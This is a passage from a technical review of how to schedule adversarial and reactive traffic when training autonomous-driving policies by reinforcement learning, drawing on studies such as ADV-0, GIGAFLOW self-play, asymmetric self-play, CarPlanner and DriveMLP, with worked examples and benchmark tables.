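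Suppose a drive earns 60 points if it succeeds and 5 if it ends in a crash. A hostile car alongside the ego vehicle has so far caused a crash in 20% of episodes, so the critic estimates the position's value at 49 points. The adversary then improves and causes a crash in 50% of episodes, which lowers the true value to 32.5. Easing off is now worth 38 points and holding speed is worth 27. Easing off is 5.5 points better than average, but compared with the critic's outdated estimate it looks 11 points worse than expected, and holding speed looks 22 points worse.

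The two actions keep their ranking, so over many episodes the error averages out of the gradient and only adds noise. The error does more harm when the algorithm also uses the critic's estimates in place of rewards it hasn't yet observed, as many do. Suppose that dropping back behind the hostile car leads to a position worth 45 points, which the critic estimates correctly. Staying alongside is worth 32.5, but the critic's estimate is still 49. The policy will then learn to stay alongside, where the new adversary is most dangerous.

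Stored experience makes the problem last longer. Algorithms such as soft actor-critic (SAC) and TD3 learn repeatedly from a buffer of past steps, some of which involve earlier versions of the adversary. The ADV-0 paper describes two precautions: keeping the buffer small enough to hold mostly recent steps, and leaving the policy enough time to adapt between adversary updates. The researchers also see some benefit in the older steps, because the mix of past adversaries discourages the policy from specialising in the current one. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another common method, avoids old data by discarding each batch after learning from it.

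The paper also contains a proof that the game can settle despite both sides changing. It replaces the strict worst case with a softer version that stays close to ordinary traffic, and updates the value $V$ of each state $s$ as follows:

$$(\mathcal T V)(s)=\max_a\left(-\tau\log \mathbb E_{Y\sim G_0}\left[\exp\left(-\frac{R(s,a)+\gamma V(s')}{\tau}\right)\right]\right)$$

The hostile path $Y$ comes from the original motion predictor $G_0$, and $s'$ is the state it leads to. The temperature $\tau$ sets how pessimistic the estimate is. If 90% of paths leave the policy with 60 points and 10% leave it with 5, a very high temperature gives the average of 54.5, a temperature near zero gives the worst case of 5, and a temperature of 10 gives about 28.

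Applying this update to two different sets of value estimates shrinks the distance between them to at most $\gamma$ times its previous value, so the estimates converge to a single solution from any starting point. With the discount of 0.99 used in the experiments, the remaining error halves within 69 rounds. But the proof assumes that both sides find their exact best response in every round. Real training uses only 32 candidate paths, estimates the return for each, and improves the policy in small, noisy steps, so the proof makes a stable outcome plausible but does not guarantee it.

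Freezing the adversary stops the target from moving, and the researchers tried this with TD3. They trained the path generator once against the initial policy, with the same number of updates as in the full method, and then kept it fixed for a million steps. The resulting policy crashed in 37.8% of scenes, averaged over several kinds of test traffic, compared with 34.4% for a policy trained only in log replay and 25.5% for one trained against a continually updated generator. The frozen generator had learned the weaknesses of the initial policy, which could hardly drive, and those weaknesses soon disappeared.

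The result comes from one learning algorithm and the paper reports no spread, so the gap between 37.8% and 34.4% may be noise. The updated generator's advantage is much larger. The moving-target argument therefore supports delaying the adversary or changing it slowly, but gives little reason to keep it fixed throughout.

One drawback of a non-reactive start is that the critic learns its value estimates in traffic without attacks. After a long phase in log replay, these estimates suddenly become too optimistic when the attacks begin. Increasing the attacks gradually spreads this change over more of the training.

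### The cost of a training step

ADV-0 reports the training speed of three methods on two professional graphics cards. CAT completed about 250,000 training steps an hour, so a million steps took 4 hours. ADV-0 with a fixed generator completed 222,000 an hour. When the generator was updated as the policy improved, the speed fell to about 170,000 an hour and a million steps took 5.9 hours, nearly 50% longer than with CAT. Memory use rose from 18.9 to 23.4 gigabytes.

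An easy first phase saves some of this time. If the first 300,000 of a million steps ran at CAT's speed and the rest at the speed of the full ADV-0, the run would finish about 35 minutes (around 10%) sooner. Log replay should be faster than CAT because it needs no search for a hostile path, but the paper gives no speed for it.

Researchers usually count training steps, which hides this time saving. A curriculum that needs as many steps as direct adversarial training can still finish sooner. At these speeds, though, the difference is modest. If the easy steps teach the policy little that it can use later, a few extra hours of training against the adversary cancel the benefit.

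### Attacks that are too strong or too weak

A training method can make the attacks milder throughout instead of changing the traffic in stages. ADV-0 can do this by choosing its attacks at a higher temperature. In a comparison of several settings, a moderate temperature of 0.1 produced better policies than always choosing the worst attack. A temperature of 5.0 also did worse than 0.1, because the choice became nearly random and the attacks no longer concentrated on the policy's weaknesses.

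These values presumably apply to rescaled returns. If the formula used raw scores, where two attacks can easily differ by 20 points, a temperature of 0.1 would already pick the worst attack almost every time.

The researchers suggest that the strictest setting probably fails because the attacker overwhelms the policy early in training. That would fit the toy model, since a policy that almost never succeeds has little to learn from. But the experiment can't distinguish this explanation from another. A method that always picks the worst candidate also shows the policy a narrower range of attacks, which could harm training at any stage.

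A more direct test would start at a high temperature and lower it once the policy could drive. If early attacks cause the harm, this run should do at least as well as one that stays at 0.1 throughout. If the lack of variety matters more, performance should get worse as the temperature approaches zero, even after a gentle start. The comparison of temperatures shows that attack strength matters, but it gives little evidence about when the strong attacks should come.

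### Two million steps without divergence

In the ADV-0 paper's experiments, updating the adversary did not make training visibly less stable. The paper reports runs of two million steps with CAT, with ADV-0 using a fixed generator, and with the full ADV-0. None of the five random seeds diverged for any of the three methods, whereas some should have failed if strong opponents regularly disrupted early training. The standard deviation of crash rates was also similar, at 3.4 percentage points for CAT and 2.8 for the full ADV-0.

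The two-million-step runs may well have had a soft start, so they may not be evidence that one is unnecessary. According to the paper's appendix, all the adversarial training methods shared a curriculum for how often attacks occurred and how intense they were. The listed settings include a minimum probability of 0.1 for that curriculum, which suggests that as few as one early episode in ten contained an attack. The paper does not give separate settings for the two-million-step runs. If they followed the shared curriculum, they show that training is stable with a soft start, but not whether it is stable without one.

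The appendix also mentions a "warm-up rollout". ADV-0 needs at least one stored drive through a scene before it can rank hostile paths there, so the current policy drives through each new scene once in log replay. This supplies the stored drive but doesn't train the policy on easier traffic first.

Five seeds are also too few to rule out occasional failures. If 45% of runs diverged, all five would still avoid divergence about one time in twenty. A run can also learn slowly without diverging, so these results could not show whether an easier start saves time even if the researchers had turned the curriculum off.

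The shared curriculum also affects how to interpret the temperature experiment. If those runs began with few attacks, the policy already had some protection early in training, so it is less plausible that the strictest setting overwhelmed it at that stage.

### Self-play from the first step

The strongest counterexample to the need for a non-reactive start comes from self-play, where copies of the policy drive the other vehicles. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy at Apple in reactive traffic from the first step, without using any recordings of human driving. Their simulator, GIGAFLOW, ran 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. A full run covered 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

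Each road user starts at a random place on one of eight maps and has to reach a random destination. A single policy network with three million parameters controls all of them. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws a vehicle size and a set of reward weights for each road user. The weights determine how much collisions, red lights, comfort and lane keeping count in its reward. As a result, some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. When controlling a road user, the policy receives that user's weights but not anyone else's, so it has to cope with neighbours whose intentions it can't observe.

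Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested snapshots of the policy on a highway where an obstruction forces several lanes to merge into one. They measured experience in state transitions, each of which is one time step for one road user.

| Transitions seen in training | Behaviour at the blocked highway |
|---|---|
| 100 million | Cars leave their lanes and crash |
| 1 billion | Cars drive forward and avoid collisions, but only those on the right get through |
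| 5 billion | Merging appears, but cars in the leftmost lane usually fail |
| 10 billion | Cars sometimes merge from the left lane, but not reliably |
| 100 billion | All cars get through without incident |

The policy thus learned to stay on the road before it learned to merge, although nobody scheduled the tasks in that order. The other cars may have provided the curriculum. At first they are as unskilled as the learner. They swerve and crash but don't target other cars, and a car can often get past them by luck. As the policy improves, the other cars improve too, because they run on the same network. They stop hitting each other at random and begin to compete for the same gaps. The learner's chance of success can therefore stay away from zero and one, where the learning signal disappears.

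CAT does not start with easier attacks. A fully trained motion predictor generates its attacks, so they are competent from the first episode, when the policy is weakest.

Self-play also weakens the other two arguments for an easy start. Training succeeds even though every opponent changes with each update. One likely reason is that the opponents change only as fast as the policy does, and PPO gives the critic fresh data after every change. The variety of driving styles may also help, since no single habit dominates the traffic. The opponents need little extra compute, because one pass through the network chooses the actions of all road users and nearly all of them supply training data. The researchers put the cost of training at under $5 per million kilometres, or less than $8,000 for the whole run.

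The explanation based on equally unskilled opponents remains a conjecture, because the main experiments do not compare self-play with a version that starts in easier traffic. GIGAFLOW has no scheduled easy phase, but it includes easy situations throughout training. The number of road users in a world varies from one to the maximum, so some worlds are almost empty and an untrained policy can learn to steer there with little interference. A separate reward for forward movement also sped up the early stages.

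As the policy's driving improved, orderly traffic came to dominate the data. The critic could predict its outcomes, so these steps produced almost no learning signal. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore discarded every step where the gap between the outcome and the critic's prediction was below 1% of a running average of each batch's largest gap. This removed about 80% of the data over the whole run, and more than 90% in the early rounds. Training ran 2.3 times as fast, and the policies became more robust in the researchers' experiments. The filter works somewhat like an automatic curriculum, except that it selects moments within an episode instead of the usual whole scenes.

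### How far the self-play result reaches

In simulation, the finished policy drove an average of more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, or about 17.5 years of continuous driving. Every other driver in that test was a copy of the same policy, with its reward weights set to put safety first. The researchers also reduced the random disturbances to the vehicles' motion and let the policy act more often than in training. For reference, they note that human drivers in the United States average roughly 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but humans share the road with much less careful drivers. The 3 million figure measures how safely the policy drives among careful copies of itself and doesn't directly measure how it would handle a hostile car.

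The policy also beat the best earlier systems on three benchmarks without having trained on any of them or with their drivers. In Waymax, where IDM controls the other cars, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The researchers reviewed each collision and judged that the policy could have avoided only five. In most of the others, an IDM car had driven into the policy's car or the scene had begun with two road users already overlapping. On nuPlan, the policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes. Nine of those collisions were unavoidable because of faulty starting positions or sensor noise.

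Of these tests, the benchmark for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, comes closest to an attack because it includes pedestrians and cyclists who dart into the road as the ego vehicle approaches. They caused 20% of the policy's recorded infractions there. The researchers argue that a policy could prevent those collisions only by overfitting to that scenario, since the pedestrians don't react to an evasive manoeuvre. That may be right, but a policy faces much the same problem with an adversary that follows a fixed path.

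Training also included dangerous drivers. Up to 5% of road users occasionally failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply for no reason. This taught the policy not to rely on others behaving sensibly. But no road user in GIGAFLOW was rewarded for making another one crash, whereas an adversary deliberately looks for positions from which the ego vehicle can't escape. The experiment therefore shows that a policy can start training against reactive traffic, but not whether it could start against reactive adversaries.

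Scale limits the comparison even more. The GIGAFLOW run used over a trillion transitions, about a million times as many as a standard ADV-0 run, which uses a million steps. After 100 million transitions, a hundred times the length of a full ADV-0 run, the self-play policy was still leaving its lane and crashing. The ratio is not a fair measure of efficiency, because GIGAFLOW's vehicles drive long routes through dense traffic, while ADV-0's policy drives scenes of a few seconds. Still, a slow start matters much more in a run of a million steps than in one of a trillion, so an easier start could help a great deal in the shorter run even if it made no difference to the final policy.

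### Opponents that must be able to solve their own scenarios

In *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play* (2024), published a year before GIGAFLOW, Zhang, Biswas and colleagues at the self-driving company Waabi and the University of Toronto pointed out a weakness of ordinary self-play. All the drivers share the goal of avoiding collisions, so they learn to cooperate, and the traffic becomes repetitive. The paper gives a teacher policy and a student policy different goals. The teacher creates scenarios that it can solve but the student cannot, and the student learns to solve them. Other researchers had already used the same idea to find goals for a learning agent to practise.

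The method runs each scene twice. In one run, the teacher drives some of the cars and the student drives the rest. In the other, the teacher drives all of them and has to show that a collision was avoidable. The teacher's reward is

$$R_{\text{teacher}}=C_{\text{mixed}}-C_{\text{alone}}+w\,(L_{\text{mixed}}+L_{\text{alone}})$$

Here $C_{\text{mixed}}$ is the expected number of student-driven cars that collide in the shared run, and $C_{\text{alone}}$ is the expected total number of cars that collide when the teacher drives alone. The two $L$ terms measure how closely each run resembles recorded traffic, and $w$ is the weight given to that resemblance. The student's reward is $-C_{\text{mixed}}+w\,L_{\text{mixed}}$.

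Leaving realism aside, in a scene with one teacher-driven car that cuts in and one student-driven car, a gentle cut-in that causes no crash earns the teacher nothing. A cut-in that makes a crash unavoidable earns −1, because one student-driven car crashes in the shared run and both cars crash when the teacher drives both. If the student crashes but the teacher would not, the cut-in earns 1. Once the student has learned to handle it, the reward falls to zero and the teacher has to find a different scenario. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a natural curriculum of increasing difficulty.

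The teacher could gain an unfair advantage by cutting in hard on the student and gently on itself. To prevent this, the researchers record the hostile car's actions in one of the two runs and replay them in the other, so both drivers face the same manoeuvre. The hostile car is therefore non-reactive in the replayed run. They also propose splitting the teacher into two parts, one that attacks and one that demonstrates the solution. The demonstrator then has the same design as the student, so the student can in principle learn anything the demonstrator does.

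They prove that if training in this game reaches an equilibrium and both networks can represent any behaviour, the student will fail a solvable scenario only if every solution is much less realistic than the failure, with a log-likelihood gap of more than $1/w$. The proof uses the fact that a student that does worse than the teacher in the same position could improve by copying it. The guarantee covers only scenarios somewhat more realistic than the ones the teacher proposes at equilibrium, and actual training may never reach equilibrium.

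The reward also doesn't ensure that scenarios are easy enough to learn from. It is highest when the student crashes every time, which is where the toy model's gradient vanishes. The demonstration proves that a solution exists, but the student may still be far from finding it. The teacher has to learn the solution too, which keeps the scenarios from getting far beyond its own driving ability.

In the group's experiments, asymmetric self-play produced simulated drivers with significantly fewer collisions in both ordinary and unusually difficult traffic. The researchers then used those drivers to generate training data for a separate self-driving system, which reached its goals more often and collided less than systems trained on real data alone or with existing adversarial methods. Both the scenarios and their order differed in those comparisons, so the improvement could come from better scenarios,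 better ordering, or both.

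## What a policy learns from traffic that ignores it

Starting in non-reactive traffic helps only if the behavior a policy learns among replayed cars still works once other cars respond or attack. Some of that behavior is sound, but some comes from features of log replay that don't exist on real roads.

### A merge into recorded traffic

Suppose a recording shows a human joining a main road where traffic moves at 17 metres per second. The driver of car B, which was following car A, slowed to let the human in, and this opened a 35-metre gap between the two cars. The human's car, which is five metres long, entered the middle of the gap, with 15 metres free in front and 15 behind.

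Under log replay, car B slows at the same moment on every run, even if the ego vehicle is still far back on the slip road. The policy can learn to wait for a gap that always opens on time, so it never has to negotiate for space. Yadav and Meisen (2026) criticise log replay for this reason in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*.

If the policy reaches the merge one second later than the human did, at the same speed, it is 17 metres further back. Car B's front was only 15 metres behind the human's car, so the two cars now overlap. A real driver in car B would probably have braked, but the replayed car drives on, and the policy receives the full collision penalty for arriving a second late.

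Replayed traffic also gives the policy a false idea of how often other drivers make room. Suppose that merging now gains 15 points of progress over waiting if the car behind yields, and loses 45 points if it doesn't. If the car yields with probability $q$, merging pays on average when

$$15q>45(1-q),\qquad\text{that is, when } q>0.75$$

A replayed car that kept its speed in the recording yields with probability $q = 0$, so the policy learns to wait. On a road where nine in ten drivers would make room, the policy would wait far too often.

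### Cars that yield too easily

Suppose instead that the IDM formula drives car B, and the ego vehicle merges 15 metres ahead of it at 15 metres per second. With the illustrative values used earlier for the IDM car, car B brakes at about 6.5 m/s², more than three times the formula's comfortable deceleration. The merge succeeds, so $q$ is close to 1 and the reward favours pushing in. A reward based only on progress and collisions does not penalise forcing another driver into an emergency stop.

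Fu and colleagues measured the effect in Waymax. They trained one set of policies in log replay and another among IDM cars, then tested each set in both kinds of traffic. They used a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of each available action and takes the one with the highest estimate. The reward penalised only collisions and leaving the road. The last column compares the distance driven along the route with the recorded human's.

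| Trained in | Tested in | Collisions | Off the road | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | Log replay | 8.7% | 5.2% | 194% |
| Log replay | IDM traffic | 4.9% | 4.3% | 215% |
| IDM traffic | Log replay | 25.2% | 4.9% | 163% |
| IDM traffic | IDM traffic | 6.5% | 3.7% | 178% |

The policies trained among IDM cars crashed nearly four times as often when the other cars stopped making way for them. Fu and colleagues think these policies exploited the IDM cars, which brake to avoid collisions and so leave the policies little need to learn to do so themselves.

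Policies trained in log replay seem to have learned more general habits. Even in IDM traffic, their collision rate was 4.9%, compared with 6.5% for the IDM-trained policies. The standard deviations over three training runs are 0.7 and 0.3 percentage points, so the difference is probably real.

These policies all drove 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the recorded humans, which takes a car away from the recorded path within seconds. In some of the log-replay collisions, a replayed car therefore probably drove into the ego vehicle, but Fu and colleagues don't separate crashes by cause. Such collisions can hardly explain the 25%, though, because the policies trained in log replay travelled even further and crashed about a third as often in the same test.

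At junctions, IDM cars have the opposite fault. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes IDM cars that hold the centre of their lane and take the right of way without yielding to the ego vehicle. Both faults arise because the formula depends only on the vehicle directly ahead, so an IDM car brakes hard for a car that has already pushed in front of it and ignores one that approaches from the side. A policy that trains among such cars gets little practice at settling with another driver who goes first.

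### Who has priority

The most direct evidence for non-reactive training comes from *CarPlanner* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a planner trained by reinforcement learning on about 176,000 nuPlan scenes. During training it plans eight seconds ahead, one second at a time, and needs a model of how the surrounding traffic will move.

In the non-reactive version, a network forecasts every other road user's whole path at the start, and those paths stay fixed. In the reactive version, a similar network moves the other road users one step at a time, taking the ego vehicle's latest position into account. Neither version uses log replay in training, but the fixed paths, like replayed ones, don't change in response to the ego vehicle.

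The researchers tested both versions on 261 scenes in log replay. nuPlan scores each aspect of driving from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| Aspect of driving | Trained with non-reactive traffic | Trained with reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 94.1 | 91.0 |
| Avoiding collisions | 99.2 | 96.9 |
| Staying on the road | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Progress | 95.1 | 91.3 |
| Comfort | 91.1 | 90.0 |

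The non-reactive version did better on everything except staying on the road, where the two were practically equal. The difference in the collision score corresponds to about six of the 261 scenes.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to right of way. A planner trained with reactive traffic drives as if it can negotiate with others as an equal, but non-reactive traffic effectively has the right of way. In one test scene, this planner moved forward as if pedestrians would let it through, and it hit them 12 seconds into the scene.

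But those pedestrians were recordings, so they could not yield to any planner. A log-replay test favours a planner that never expects others to make room, and the paper reports no reactive test of the version trained with reactive traffic. The comparison therefore does not show which version would be safer among people who respond.

The training settings also gave the policy little reward for negotiating with other drivers. CarPlanner's discount factor is 0.1 per one-second step, so a reward two seconds ahead counts for only 1% of an immediate one. A merge that brings reward only after another driver has made room adds almost nothing to the return.

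The non-reactive version's overall score fell from 94.1 on nuPlan's non-reactive test to 91.1 on the reactive one, while the score of PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, rose from 90.1 to 91.6. Zhang and colleagues attribute the shortfall to training only in non-reactive traffic. That may well be part of the reason, but PDM-Closed also has an advantage in the reactive test because it builds its candidate plans with the IDM formula, the same rule that controls the cars around it.

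Reactive training did better than non-reactive training in an experiment where the test traffic also responded. In *Analyzing Closed-loop Training Techniques for Realistic Traffic Agent Models*, Bitzer, Cimurs and colleagues trained networks to imitate human drivers around German motorway entries and exits. During training, some networks controlled every car in the scene, while others controlled one car at a time as the rest replayed their recordings. In the reported tests, both kinds of network controlled all the cars, about 26 per scene, for up to ten seconds.

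Training all the cars together led to fewer collisions than training among replayed cars for seven of the nine learning methods, and one method tied. The largest difference came with a method whose training signal combined closeness to the recorded paths, the output of a second network trained to distinguish simulated driving from real driving, and a collision penalty. With this method, 0.17% of cars collided after joint training and 1.28% after training among replayed cars. Most of the other differences were much smaller, and several were within the spread of the five training runs.

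One plausible reason for the large gap is that only one of the two cars can prevent a crash in log replay. When the network drives both, it can learn to avoid the crash as either car. But the test also favours joint training because it repeats the conditions the network trained in. In both CarPlanner and the motorway experiment, the version that did best was the one whose training traffic resembled the test traffic. The Waymax result is harder to explain that way, because the policies trained in log replay had fewer collisions in both tests.

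### The recorded human as a reference

Canevaro and colleagues make the strongest case for staying non-reactive throughout. In log replay, every other car is where it was when the human drove the scene, so the human's recorded path remains a workable answer at every step. If the other cars reacted, that path could soon lead into a car that had moved. Their policy, DriveMLP, therefore trains only in log replay, with this reward for matching the human's position and speed:

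$$r=0.7\,\exp\left(-\frac{\delta}{3\kappa}\right)+0.3\,\exp\left(-\frac{|v-v_h|}{4}\right)$$

Here $\delta$ is the distance between the ego vehicle and the human's recorded position at that moment, and $\kappa$ is how far the human moved in that step. Dividing by $\kappa$ allows larger errors at higher speeds. The ego vehicle's speed is $v$ and the human's is $v_h$, both in metres per second.

If the human moved 1.5 metres in a step and the ego vehicle is three metres behind and two metres per second slower, it earns 0.54 out of a possible 1. If it falls six metres behind, it earns 0.37. The policy thus gets feedback on every small error, whereas a reward based only on collisions would give it none until it crashed.

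The researchers compare this with DAgger, a method in which an expert labels the right action in situations the learner has reached. With plain imitation, a small error can carry the learner into situations missing from the recordings, where it makes further errors. If $\epsilon$ is the average error per step and $T$ the number of steps, the loss of performance can reach $2T^2\epsilon$. With DAgger's corrections, the limit is $T\epsilon$. Over 15 steps with the same error, the first limit is 30 times the second. Canevaro and colleagues argue that the recorded path offers a similar benefit without needing an expert to label actions.

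The analogy is imperfect because the recording shows where the human was, not what the human would have done from the policy's position. In the merge example, a policy that arrives a second late finds car B beside it and the human's recorded position 17 metres ahead. The reward favours catching up. A careful driver might drop back and join behind car B, but that would move the ego vehicle further from the recorded path and lower its reward.

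DriveMLP limits this problem by ending an episode early, with a penalty of 1, if the ego vehicle leaves the road, hits something, or drives more than twice as fast as the human did. Removing the speed rule lowered the policy's score by 3.5 points in log replay and by 2.4 among IDM cars. Stopping episodes that have drifted too far from the recording therefore seems to help, although the policy still receives the full penalty when a replayed car drives into the ego vehicle.

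Canevaro and colleagues tested the finished policy in both nuPlan modes on three sets of scenes. The table compares it with the same network trained by plain imitation and with Flow Planner, the best earlier planner that learned by imitation. Each cell gives the score in log replay, then the score among IDM cars.

| Planner | Val14 | Test14 | Test14-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same network, plain imitation | 53.6 / 32.4 | 30.4 / 33.0 | 17.1 / 19.5 |
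| Flow Planner | 90.4 / 83.3 | 89.9 / 82.9 | 76.5 / 70.4 |
| DriveMLP | 90.4 / 86.5 | 86.4 / 87.1 | 76.7 / 74.5 |

DriveMLP was trained without reactive cars, yet it beat Flow Planner on all three sets when the other cars reacted. When IDM controlled the traffic, DriveMLP's score fell by 3.9 points on Val14, compared with 7.1 for Flow Planner, and rose slightly on Test14. The researchers suspect that planners trained by plain imitation use the positions of other cars as cues to what the human did next, and that these cues fail when the cars move differently. A policy whose training includes the consequences of its own mistakes may depend more on how its own vehicle is moving.

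These results show that non-reactive training can produce a policy that performs well in IDM traffic. They can't show that reactive training would do worse, because no version of DriveMLP was trained among reactive cars, and with this reward one hardly could be. The comparison also leaves out rule-based planners such as PDM-Closed.

DriveMLP was also less safe in reactive traffic. On Val14, it caused a collision in about 2.7% of scenes in log replay and 5.6% among IDM cars. Its score fell from 95 to 84 near several other vehicles and from 89 to 74 when starting a left turn. Diffusion Planner, another imitation planner, lost about as much in both kinds of scene, so the losses may come from the IDM cars as much as from DriveMLP's training.

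Despite its good results among IDM cars, DriveMLP also lost its lead on InterPlan, a benchmark that adds rare and difficult interactions to nuPlan scenes. On the official set of 80 scenes, it scored 37, about the same as Flow Planner, while another imitation planner, PLUTO, scored 49. On a larger set of 335 scenes, it scored 58, compared with 62 for Flow Planner.

### Two kinds of reactive test

Canevaro and colleagues replayed the recorded human drives on Val14 in nuPlan's reactive test, where IDM cars make up the traffic. The drives scored 82.0, below DriveMLP's 86.5. This score is a poor measure of how well the humans drove, because they were responding to real drivers, whom the IDM cars replaced.

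Peng and colleagues replaced the IDM cars with a learned model of traffic. The model uses diffusion to generate movements like those in the recordings and updates them as the scene develops. Only the cars most likely to interact with the ego vehicle react, and the others follow their recorded paths. The researchers tested eight planners on an ordinary and a hard set of scenes, first with IDM cars and then with the learned ones. The table gives the scores of the five best-known planners and of the replayed human drive.

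| Planner | Ordinary, IDM | Ordinary, learned | Hard, IDM | Hard, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed human drive | 75.9 | 94.3 | 68.8 | 85.9 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules and learning) | 91.3 | 90.5 | 76.1 | 67.4 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 91.6 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 83.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| IDM as the planner (rules) | 72.4 | 70.8 | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 78.9 | 85.0 | 60.3 | 73.4 |

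On the ordinary scenes, all eight planners finished in the same order in both tests, although PDM-Closed's lead over Diffusion Planner shrank from about eight points to two. On the hard scenes, Diffusion Planner moved from third to first and PlanTF from fifth to second, while PDM-Hybrid and PDM-Closed dropped from the top two places to third and fourth.

The learned cars probably drive more like humans than the IDM cars do. In a separate comparison, Diffusion Planner controlled the ego vehicle and collided with learned cars in 1.5% of cases, about the same as with replayed cars, and with IDM cars in 2.3%. But the new test has its own bias toward the recorded human drive and any planner that imitates one, because it trains its traffic on human recordings and replays the less relevant cars exactly.

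This matters for judging non-reactive training because CarPlanner and DriveMLP were both tested reactively among IDM cars. CarPlanner scored half a point below PDM-Closed on ordinary scenes. Among the learned cars, PDM-Closed lost one point on ordinary scenes and eight on hard ones, so CarPlanner might well have finished ahead. This is a guess, because neither CarPlanner nor DriveMLP was among the eight planners tested with learned cars.

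### Habits to keep and habits to unlearn

A non-reactive start teaches vehicle control well. A policy that drives in log replay has to stay on the road and recover from its own errors, and neither skill depends on how other drivers respond. When Canevaro and colleagues added random noise to the steering and acceleration, DriveMLP still scored above 82 in IDM traffic on Val14, while Diffusion Planner fell to nearly 40.

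A policy trained on log replay also learns to avoid cars that won't move aside, a habit worth keeping. It carried over to IDM traffic in Waymax, and it should be even more useful against a fixed-path adversary, which doesn't react either. The policy would mainly have to learn to leave more room and act earlier.

Giving way is less reliable against a reactive adversary, which can slow down too and attack again. Cars in log replay don't respond to the policy, so it can't learn from them how its actions might provoke or deter another driver. None of the experiments in this section included a hostile car, so they don't measure how quickly a policy would learn this after a non-reactive start.

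A policy trained in traffic that ignores it has to unlearn the habit of waiting when it drives among ordinary drivers. One failure that Canevaro and colleagues describe is a policy missing a brief chance to cross a junction. One would expect this from training among cars that never make room, but a single example is weak evidence, and the reward for copying the human's timing could have had the same effect.

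Starting training in IDM traffic looks riskier than starting in log replay. IDM cars help to prevent crashes, and the policies that Fu and colleagues trained among them came to depend on that help, which an adversary would withdraw at once. Self-play avoids some of this difficulty because the other drivers react from the first step but don't always give way.

### Mixing instead of ordering

Training can also include both kinds of traffic from the beginning. Yadav and Meisen tried this with a network that predicts the ego vehicle's path from recorded human driving. During training, the network follows its own predictions for two seconds at a time, then learns to return to the human's path from wherever it ends up. This is supervised learning, so there is no reward or collision penalty.

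The surrounding cars either replayed their recordings or followed a learned model that took the ego vehicle's position into account. In the mixed version, a random half of the cars in each scene replayed their recordings and the rest followed the model. The table gives the percentage of six-second test drives that ended in a collision, by how often the network replanned. The first row is for a network that learned from recordings without driving in simulation.

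| Training traffic | Every 6 s | Every 3 s | Every 2 s | Every 1.5 s | Every 1 s | Every 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No simulation | 2.98 | 2.69 | 2.49 | 2.53 | 2.74 | 3.95 |
| Log replay | 2.96 | 2.59 | 2.38 | 2.31 | 2.24 | 3.08 |
| Reactive | 2.89 | 2.51 | 2.24 | 2.13 | 2.10 | 3.35 |
| Half and half | 2.90 | 2.49 | 2.18 | 2.06 | 2.00 | 3.10 |

The mixture did best at the four middle settings, and Yadav and Meisen call it the most robust choice. But its lead over fully reactive training is small. With a new plan every second, the rate was 2.00% for the mixture and 2.10% for fully reactive training, each with a standard deviation of about 0.16 points. At that setting, driving in log replay at all cut the rate from 2.74% to 2.24%, about two-thirds of the total improvement. Making half the cars reactive cut it by another 0.24 points.

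The averages don't show how the results changed during each drive. In the first second, reactive training led to at least 23% fewer collisions than log replay. Between four and six seconds, training in log replay did better, especially when the network planned every half second. The researchers suggest that reactive training teaches the network to negotiate, while replayed traffic stays assertive for longer. The learned cars used in reactive training may drift or become passive as a simulation goes on.

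The explanation for the first second is doubtful. The network may have learned to negotiate, but every car in the test was a replay and could not have responded. Reactive training may instead have helped by putting the other cars in more varied positions.

Some of the benefit may also come from learning to forecast the other cars, which reactive training requires. Adding this forecasting task while keeping the traffic in log replay reduced collisions by 3% to 5% when the policy replanned every one to two seconds. Fully reactive training reduced them by 6% to 8% at the same settings.

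There is a better reason to expect mixing to help in reinforcement learning, where it can teach the policy to watch how other cars respond. In the merge example, pushing in is worthwhile only if car B yields with a probability above 0.75. If only half the cars yield, a policy that treats them all alike should wait. It can do better by watching whether car B has started to slow, because slowing cars are much more likely to yield. A policy trained only with replayed cars, or only with cars that always yield, has no reason to check how car B responds.

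No experiment here compares mixing the two kinds of traffic with training in one and then the other. Such a comparison would need three policies trained for the same number of steps in each kind of traffic: one that starts in log replay, one that starts in reactive traffic, and one that trains in both throughout. Each would then be tested in both kinds of traffic and against a hostile car. The order could matter a lot, because a policy's estimate of how often others yield depends most on the traffic it trained in last. A policy that starts in log replay and finishes among IDM cars could end up pushing in, even if it was cautious at first.

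## Fixed schedules for introducing adversaries

A fixed schedule sets in advance when the policy faces adversaries, usually by counting training steps. The schedule doesn't depend on how well the policy is driving, so a policy that learns slowly faces its first attacks at the same point as one that learns quickly. Some schedules switch between separate stages, while others gradually make the attacks more frequent or more aggressive.

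### Rule-based cars first, then an attacker

Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025), in *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used three steps on a simulated four-lane highway. They first trained a policy with PPO among cars that followed the IDM formula and a rule for changing lanes. They then froze that policy and trained a hostile driver to make it crash. Finally, they used PPO to train a policy among these hostile drivers, which react during the episode but no longer learn.

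The hostile driver earns 1 point if only the ego vehicle crashes and 0.5 if both crash, and it loses 1 if it crashes alone. Forcing the ego vehicle into a third car therefore earns twice as many points as ramming it. If ramming always works, the hostile driver should try this only if it would succeed more than half the time.

The driving policy chooses among five actions: move one lane left, move one lane right, speed up, slow down or carry on. A built-in controller does the steering, so the first step can't provide one of the main benefits of starting in easy traffic, which is teaching the policy to keep the car on the road.

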